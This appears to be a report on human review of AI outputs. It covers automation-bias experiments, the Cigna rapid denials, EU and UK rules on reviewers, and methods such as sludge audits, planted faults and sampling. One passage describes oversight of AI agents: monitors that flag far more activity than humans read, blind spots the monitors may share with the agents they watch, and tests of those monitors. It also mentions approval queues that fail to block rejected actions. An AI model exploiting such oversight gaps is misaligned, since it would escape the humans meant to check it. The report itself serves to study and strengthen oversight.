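The order also made little difference when the AI was accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did better than clinicians who used traditional resources (75%), and the AI alone scored 90%. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the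 AI's.

Other ways of making people stop and think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites experiments in which forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably the people designers most want to influence.

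In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested short compulsory questions on 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind its plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one.

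Forced pauses can annoy users. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In their own study, participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better, so a company that relied on its users' opinions would have chosen the less effective design.

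The extra time needed to answer questions before seeing suggestions is easier to estimate than to find in these trials. Caseworkers without a chatbot typically took 38 seconds per question, so answering all 45 questions first would take about 28 minutes, plus the time to read the suggestions. Caseworkers who saw the suggestions straight away took about 28 minutes in total.

Reviewers can also ask an AI to make the judgements required of them. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to different ways of sharing report writing with AI. One group had to evaluate and revise drafts that the AI had written, but could still consult it. Logs showed that the students most inclined to depend on AI asked it to do the evaluating.

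Another compulsory step, correcting whatever one rejects, changed which mistakes people made more than how many in one experiment. This was the experiment with 2,784 people that showed extra effort discourages corrections, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Those who had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure accepted more wrong figures, but rejected fewer right ones, than those who only had to click "incorrect". Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

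Beck and colleagues also varied the order of good and bad outputs by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how people judged the next seven. But participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught far more hidden faults straight after a visible failure. They knew from the failed test that the AI was wrong, whereas Beck's participants had to work it out for themselves and may not have realised that the early suggestions were wrong.

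### Time limits, batches and breaks

We would expect time pressure to make reviewers rely more on the AI, and it did in a 2022 experiment that Beck and colleagues cite. In visual search, however, Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not reliably change the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The tasks with short limits may have been easier, so this is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless.

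Giving people more time doesn't guarantee better review either. In Beck's experiment, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall. After adjustment for people's characteristics, slower participants caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. More time may not help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule needed to spot an error. People caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

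Reviewers may do important work while they aren't typing. When Dissanayake's participants fixed a hidden fault, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They could have been reading or thinking, but the logs don't record which. An employer who tracked keystrokes might therefore mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones.

People speed up as they work through a batch. Beck's participants averaged 71 seconds per table on the first three tables and 48 seconds on the rest. The caseworkers also took less time per question as the test went on. Fatigue or practice could explain the speedup. Over the 45 questions, accuracy rose slightly for caseworkers with a chatbot and fell slightly for those without one.

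Neither experiment compared short batches with long ones, and 45 questions is much less than a day's work. There is even less evidence on breaks, because Schlicker and colleagues let every participant rest after 20 recordings and so had no comparison group. A manager choosing between batches of 20 and 200, or deciding when reviewers should rest, would have to test the options on the company's own reviewers.

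### Replies to patients

Doctors who review AI-drafted messages have to read the patient's question and the draft, then decide whether to edit the draft or start again. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) measured the effect of such drafts at the University of California San Diego. Doctors with access to them spent 21.8% more time reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly.

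The drafts therefore didn't save time, although patients may have valued the longer answers. The study tested a 2023 system, and current models write better drafts. But a better draft still takes time to read, and it saves the doctor work only if she can send it with few changes.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages. The physicians who reviewed the messages missed roughly 67–75% of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although omissions are usually harder to find. They may have been reading too quickly to catch much of either.

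### 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-known figure for hurried review comes from the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months in 2022. All those denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the figure in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

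Software compared the tests and treatments on each claim with a list that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and flagged claims that didn't match. Doctors then signed off on the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files, so the 1.2 seconds per case was not reading time. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50. The doctors approved the software's recommendations without checking them, but each approval went on record as a doctor's decision.

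The Cigna case shows how fast review can become when one click covers 50 decisions and nothing requires the reviewer to open a file. It can't show how an AI's advice affects a doctor's judgement, because the doctors had no medical details in front of them. The reporting describes an algorithm that matched codes, and Cigna said that it involved no AI, though people often cite the case as an example of AI denying care. The company also said that the system sped up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment.

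## What do laws require employers and AI companies to give reviewers?

A doctor signed each of Cigna's denials, so the denials would have satisfied a law that required only a person's involvement. To protect patients or people claiming benefits, a reviewer also needs enough time, suitable training, the authority to overrule the system and protection from punishment for overruling it. European and British rules differ in how many of these they require.

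### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, asylum or criminal proceedings, or as safety components of products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that these make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. These rules will therefore usually not cover an employee who checks a colleague's AI-written market report.

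Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

The Act therefore requires more than having a person present. "Necessary support" could well include time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Nor does it protect reviewers whose managers dislike their overrides.

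Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act explicitly requires only the provider to make reviewers aware of automation bias, even though tiredness and heavy workloads contribute to the bias and the deployer controls the workload. A provider might treat this as a duty to display a notice. In the food aid chatbot study, half of the participants accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked despite warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share the duty, because "necessary support" only makes sense when read together with Article 14.

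A provider can also conclude from its own assessment that a system used in a listed area poses no significant risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define what this reviewer must do. A provider can therefore use a promise of human review to help keep its system outside the rules that would have made the review adequate.

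Breaking the oversight rules can lead to a large fine, but automation bias is hard to prove from a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest experts could examine the times recorded for each decision. That would expose a reviewer who approves a case every second or two, but not one who leaves a long file open for ten minutes without reading it.

Employers also have more time to prepare, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The wording of the deployer's duty to reviewers is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (reproduced in Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

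### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, contains the strongest protection for reviewers. It covers companies, such as Uber, that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to manage it. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee their automated decisions effectively. The people who do this need the competence, training and authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job.

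Suppose a platform's software recommends closing 1,000 accounts a week, and a fair examination of each case takes 20 minutes. The platform needs about 333 hours of review a week, or nine employees working 37.5 hours each. If it employs two, they have four and a half minutes per case. A court could reasonably find that insufficient, but the directive gives no number, so the platform makes the first estimate of what is sufficient. It might argue that the staffing duty covers only employees who evaluate the effects of automated decisions, not those who make the final decision on each account.

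The directive can help data labellers too, because it covers work done online. If an automated system contributes to a decision to refuse payment for a labeller's work, the platform must give her written reasons. She can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. But the directive doesn't specifically require platforms to pay her for reading instructions or taking tests. It also applies only to work performed in the EU, so it would not help labellers working in Egypt.

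Most EU countries have yet to put these rules into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. In Germany, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers*, the chamber representing the states had recently called on the government to present a draft bill.

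### When does a person really make the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has consented to. The right belongs to the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, so the article doesn't entitle the loan officer reviewing the decision to time or training. But an employer can't necessarily avoid the article by adding a person at the end of the process.

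In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that produces automated credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, the process could count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision was decisively based on the score, even though someone at the lender could decide differently. They conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

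It remains unclear how much a person has to contribute to a decision, and outsiders can hardly ever prove who really made it. The rate at which people agree with a system is weak evidence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That is reason to suspect that officers often didn't check the recommendations, but, like the approval rates for coding agents, it can't show whether they did.

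### Guidance in Britain

*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, is more practical than any of these laws. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, appropriate time, adequate training and enough independence to challenge decisions. These expectations are guidance, not separate legal duties, but the ICO warns that token review may breach data protection law. The toolkit still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and a 2025 Act has since changed British data protection law, so the article numbers may be out of date.

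Some of the advice could add to reviewers' work. The ICO wants a log of every override and the reasons for it, which could make disagreeing with the AI slower than agreeing. An organisation could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of approvals.

The ICO also suggests, but does not require, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to test whether its reviewers' input is meaningful. Researchers plant errors in a similar way to measure miss rates.

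### What employers still decide

| Rule | Time | Training | Authority to override | Protection for the reviewer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not mentioned, but "necessary support" may include it | Required | Required | None in these articles | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | "Sufficient human resources" | Required | Required | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | Four countries met the deadline |
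| GDPR, Article 22 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied, since a person must really influence the decision | None | In force |
| ICO toolkit | Manageable caseload and appropriate time | Expected | Expected | Independence, but no explicit job protection | Guidance |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per item, a maximum number of items per shift or an acceptable miss rate for reviewers. The employer therefore decides how much checking is enough, and it saves money by asking for less. Volunteers, such as many maintainers of free software, gain little from duties that apply to employers.

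The EDPS and two American advocacy groups have described better conditions for reviewers. The EDPS paper, which does not claim to interpret the law, calls for enough time for each kind of decision, stable contracts, fair pay and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also recommends that reviewers be able to override the system without fearing the consequences, and that outside auditors check whether reviewers have enough time and whether they are suffering from alert fatigue.

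Poland's employment service shows why the EDPS asks for all of these together. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides, so extra time alone would have done little to help their advisers.

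In Australia, employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices that an automated system called Robodebt produced for people on welfare. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), written on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommends that American public benefits agencies increase the number of reviewers, and the time they have, as the number of AI decisions grows. It also recommends that agencies avoid rewarding staff for speed and count the cost of oversight before adopting a system, because that cost will probably offset some of the savings they hope for.

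They also suggest that an agency consider presuming applicants eligible when it can't review decisions on time. At present, the burden of a slow review usually falls on the applicant, who has to wait. With the presumption, some ineligible people would receive benefits, but the agency would bear the cost of its delays and so have a reason to hire more reviewers.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to fix a system's recurring errors so that caseworkers don't have to correct them one person at a time. For example, a system might regularly underestimate how much home care people with cerebral palsy need.

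Neither paper tests whether reviewers who get all this catch more errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that it isn't yet clear what training reviewers need. The evidence that review has failed for lack of the recommended measures is stronger than the evidence that those measures make it work.

### Can a duty to review do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Lawmakers require it because an algorithm may be wrong or unfair, but people often can't catch its mistakes. The requirement still reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

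Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification for public approval. The EDPS paper warns that relying on human oversight can legitimise defective systems. It recommends evaluating systems publicly before deployment and rejecting some outright, such as software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions.

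Plenty of evidence supports Green's premise, including the finding that physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. But the experiments with quoted evidence and with feedback to programmers suggest that reviewers' performance depends partly on their working conditions. If so, a law could require employers to provide conditions that improve it.

That is the basis of the best reply to Green, which is that a duty to review creates a duty to provide the resources for it. If the law requires effective review, an employer who assigns a reviewer 240 three-minute checks must give her 12 hours for the job, not two. Employers would also have less reason to buy faulty systems, because they would have to pay for the extra checking.

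Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act supports this reply, though they don't address Green's argument directly. They treat effectiveness as the legal standard because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider that never tests whether its warnings work would not meet that standard. If awareness alone proves insufficient, providers and deployers would have to take proportionate measures backed by research. The Platform Work Directive needs less interpretation because it explicitly requires sufficient staff.

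The reply is convincing about who should pay for review, but less so about whether paying for it makes a flawed system acceptable. The duty would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a reviewer needed three minutes when the employer allowed 30 seconds. More time also may not improve decisions, as the experiment with emissions tables suggests. And some faults, such as a slight gender bias in social workers' AI summaries, are almost impossible to notice when reviewing one case at a time.

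## How can the work be moved off reviewers while keeping the check?

To decide how much checking is enough, employers need to know how much time their review tools take and how many faults reviewers catch.

### Auditing a review tool

Public services already have a method for measuring this kind of effort, the sludge audit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork that wastes people's time or humiliates them. In *Sludge Audits* (2022), he argued that firms and public institutions should audit their sludge regularly, and he counted employees among the people it burdens.

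The government of New South Wales, in Australia, developed a practical method for sludge audits. According to the OECD's *Spotting the sludge*, auditors list every action a person takes from finding a service to getting a result, estimate how long each step takes, and score the experience. They also look for psychological burdens such as embarrassment and anxiety. Some governments have audited internal procedures such as recruitment, which are closer to review work than benefit claims are.

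The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation* describes more than 110 of these audits. One helped the state's heritage agency cut 41 hours from its processing time by automating a manual step. In another, an agency employee tried to nominate an item for the heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate. Designers of a review tool could learn as much by using it for a day. However, these results come from the people who run the programme, and they concern time and effort, not the quality of decisions.

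Adapted to a review tool, the audit has six steps:

1. List every demand the tool makes, including searching, waiting and returning to an interrupted task.
2. Count how often each demand occurs.
3. Time it by watching reviewers, because logs miss work outside the tool.
4. Assign the time to learning, compliance or psychological costs.
5. Name who pays for it, such as the employer, an employee who stays late or a volunteer.
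6. Record how often the demand changed an outcome.

Suppose a company has 200 engineers, and each answers 40 approval prompts a day at an average of 20 seconds per prompt. Each engineer loses about 13 minutes a day, which seems too little to budget for, but together they lose about 44 hours a day, the working time of more than five full-time engineers.

Timing might show that 8 of the 20 seconds go on understanding the command (a learning cost), 2 on clicking (a compliance cost) and 10 on recovering from the interruption (a psychological cost). A faster button could then save at most 4.4 of the 44 hours. Dividing the prompts by type would be more useful:

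| Action that needs approval | Prompts per engineer per day | Seconds each | Company hours per day | Actions refused or changed per day | Minutes of review per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test or read a file | 24 | 10 | 13.3 | 5 | 160 |
| Edit a project file | 10 | 20 | 11.1 | 20 | 33 |
| Install software or contact a new server | 4 | 50 | 11.1 | 40 | 17 |
| Delete files or change a live system | 2 | 80 | 8.9 | 40 | 13 |

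In this invented example, the prompts for tests and file reading are the obvious ones to remove. But a low refusal rate, like Claude Code's high approval rate, doesn't show whether anyone read the prompts, so the company also needs to know what its engineers miss.

### Planting known faults

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags and told screeners immediately when they had found one.

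The study shows how many planted faults a fair score needs. Its measure is reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. While the images were still challenging, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula predicted well how reliability rises with the number of images:

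new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, using 200 images raises it to 0.82 and using 400 raises it to 0.90.

A person who reviews 200 outputs a day, of which 2% contain planted faults, sees four planted faults a day and needs 25 working days to see 100. A weekly score based on 20 faults would have a reliability of only about 0.32, so an employer who rewarded each week's best reviewer would mostly be rewarding luck.

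Teams can learn more quickly by pooling their results. Ten such reviewers see 800 planted faults in 20 working days, or 100 for each hour of an eight-hour day. If they miss 40 of the 100 faults from the last hour of the day, the true miss rate for that hour is probably between 30% and 50%. The employer would notice a large decline in accuracy over the day, but not a small one.

Planted faults can make reviewers look better than they are. Airport screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real prohibited items that testers carried through security, but screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they began to recognise the images. An employer should base its planted faults on real mistakes and replace them regularly. It also needs to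 plant outputs it knows are sound so that it can measure false alarms, which the airport's data could not show.

AI companies have not yet published such results for their own safety reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Outside testers have planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable test of the human reviewers.

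A planted fault can also test whether a reviewer's decision has an effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a rejection blocks every route to the action, and that an agent needs new approval if it changes the action. The author's approval queue failed this audit. Such tests should run in an isolated copy of the system so that a planted deletion can't delete anything real.

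Some warning signs are easier to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed, and the machine's measured error rate with the rate at which reviewers override it. If the machine makes mistakes and a reviewer never overrides it, she isn't really checking its work.

### How much review does a system need?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems by how much human review each one needs for a set share of final results to be correct, whereas buyers usually compare them by accuracy. It tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence, and answers below a chosen confidence level went to a person.

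reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the confidence level and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range was at least 76%.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
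| Cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | about 84% | about 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases need about 49 hours of review with Sonnet 5 and 65 with GPT-5.4.

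But nobody reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, which looks optimistic given how often people accept wrong advice in experiments. The last row of the table is therefore as important as the second. If reviewers got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 wouldn't. Planted faults could be used to measure reviewers' accuracy, provided they were as hard as the cases the system escalates.

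The review share at a single target is also a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were more reliable, but reviewers had to check 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's scores came in steps, and the nearest usable step sent far more cases to reviewers than the target required. A buyer should compare systems at several targets.

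### Escalating fewer items

The READY results support escalating cases to reviewers based on risk. So does experience with coding agents, where sandboxing and auto mode removed many approval prompts. No other change cuts the number of reviews as much. The deployer takes on the work of building and testing the risk score. Reviewers still handle the doubtful cases, which probably take longer than average, so halving the number of reviews may save less than half their time.

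The main drawback is unseen errors. Of 1,000 cases, Sonnet 5's policy would accept 704 without review, and about 114 of those answers would be wrong. In a hospital, patients would bear the consequences.

A company can also escalate so few items that people hardly take part in the review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would keep reviewers busy for almost two years, though they could presumably speed up in an emergency. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch. Someone therefore needs to check a random sample of the items the risk score let through.

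### Getting evidence from the sender or the system

Many reviewers spend their time reconstructing what the sender already knew. Programmers told Rahman and colleagues that they would willingly review AI-written code that someone had explained and tested. Quoted evidence also helped DeepMind's raters, while an AI's verdict did not. A company could therefore require the sender to read a report and link each important figure to its source before the report enters the queue.

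Whether adding sources saves time overall depends on the number of readers. If a sender spends 15 minutes adding sources and each of ten recipients then needs two minutes to check the report instead of five, the recipients save 30 minutes in total. With only one recipient, the sender spends 15 minutes to save three. Requiring sources may still be fair in that case, because the extra work falls on the person who chose to generate the report, which gives them a reason to send fewer.

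The system can do some of this work before anyone sees the output. Wang and colleagues assessed which safeguards would have reached the error in each of their 95 failed agent runs. Human review would have reached 33% of the errors, compared with 74% for an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored, and 67% for fixing the task's terms and limits at the start. Claude again made these judgments, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, so the percentages show where to look for improvements but not how large they would be.

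In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, so human reviewers might help most by looking for what is missing. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and if the AI reviewers also raised hundreds of mistaken objections, someone would have to read those too.

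The deployer pays the computing and maintenance costs of automatic checks. Evidence can also give people false confidence, as passed tests did in the programming experiment, so the sender should state what the checks did not cover.

### Checking samples

Suppose an AI drafts 2,000 letters a week, 40 of them faulty, and a proper check takes three minutes per letter. Checking a random 200 letters instead of all of them cuts the work from 100 hours to ten, but it finds only about four of the faulty letters, and the other 36 or so are sent.

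Sampling does little to stop individual faults, but it lets the company estimate how common they are. Four faults in a sample of 200 letters suggest a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%. The company can decide beforehand what rate would make it return to full checking or withdraw the system.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording details about random subsets of AI outputs, including whether a person reviewed each output, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If someone finds a defect after a reviewer has approved the output, the company learns what the reviewer missed without having to plant defects.

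The reviewers in this example save 90 hours a week, but the people who receive the 36 faulty letters have to notice the mistakes and complain. The company should at least make correction easy and pay for it. Relying on recipients to catch mistakes may be acceptable for a letter about a library fine, but not for a payment or deletion that nobody can reverse. Mitchell and colleagues add that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so checking a sample of finished work may miss harm the agent caused while doing it.

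### Paid time, rotation and authority

The company with 200 engineers could budget for its 44 hours of daily review. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $980,000 over 220 working days. The engineers already spend these hours, so the budget mostly makes an existing cost visible and gives a manager a reason to remove useless prompts. A volunteer project has no such budget unless the companies that use its software pay for one.

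Paying reviewers for their time achieves little if they lack the authority to stop something, because review can then become what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight". Giving them that authority adds little to wages, but managers have to accept delays when reviewers use it.

Airports have long rotated screeners, but there is less evidence for the practice than one might expect. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. EU rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, although researchers know little about how performance changes during that time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A reviewer reading a 50-page transcript would lose her place if she had to stop after 20 minutes, so an employer should measure miss rates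 over the day to decide how often to rotate reviewers.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without AI to keep their skills. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of their hours. All these measures leave the work with reviewers but make the employer pay for it. They are easier to justify as fair treatment than as a way of catching more errors, since extra time alone did not reliably improve accuracy in the experiment with emissions tables.

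### What reviewers designed for themselves

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports workshops in which 12 people with grading experience, in four groups, oversaw an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's, and later called this inefficient. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the job in their free time or at weekends.

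The groups then designed their own review screens on paper. All four sorted or grouped the answers so reviewers could focus on the important ones. Two left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task, because deciding on every test drew people back into grading. Some added reminders to take a break or stop after a set time.

The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying, and arrived at twelve considerations for designers:

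| What good work offers | Considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Varied skills; a meaningful contribution | Show students who narrowly failed in a separate area |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | Show how a correction changes the overall marks |
| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | Save a test for later, or sort tests by different criteria |
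| Relationships | With other reviewers; with the people affected; with the AI | Share unusual answers with colleagues |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | Ask the AI to regrade a test instead of correcting it by hand |

These design considerations address boredom and confusion about responsibility, which shorter queues alone may not fix. But the designs can conflict with each other and with accuracy. Showing reviewers how many tests they haven't checked may overwhelm them, and an AI that resembles a friendly colleague may bias them. Some participants also liked to check the easiest or most enjoyable tests, which would leave faults in the dull ones.

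Removing the "accept" button also means that the log no longer records approvals for tests that nobody read. But a reviewer could still press "finish" after reading two tests. The groups never tested their paper designs, so it is unknown whether the designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

### Which friction to keep

Some of the effort in review is the check itself. If the 200 engineers could approve each action with a one-second key press, they would save 42 hours a day, even if nobody read another command. The Cigna doctors' batch approvals were also efficient if only time is measured. Compulsory questions about an AI's assumptions slow people down, but they reduced overreliance in one experiment.

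Public-service auditors accept this too. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* gives the example that nobody should be able to delete all the files on a computer with one click. But an extra step may not reduce the risk it was added for, as Wisconsin found with its employer form.

An employer can test whether a step is useful by leaving it out for a random half of the items and planting similar faults in both halves. If the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same without the step, the effort was wasted. If reviewers miss more faults without it, the employer can work out how much reviewer time the step takes for each extra fault caught.

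Suppose the tool makes reviewers spend 20 seconds opening the source behind an AI's main claim. They miss 40% of planted faults with this step and 55% without it, and 1% of real outputs are faulty. Among 1,000 outputs, the step catches an extra 1.5 faults and takes 5.6 hours, or about 3.7 hours per extra fault. It is worth keeping if the harm an average fault does to everyone it affects, including customers and patients, outweighs 3.7 hours of reviewers' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in miss rates, the employer needs about 170 planted faults reviewed with the step and another 170 reviewed without it.

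The same step may be worthwhile for payments and wasteful for meeting notes, so the employer should test it separately on each. A short trial also won't show benefits that take time to appear, such as the practice that keeps reviewers able to judge the work, so an employer who removes a step should measure the miss rate again some months later.
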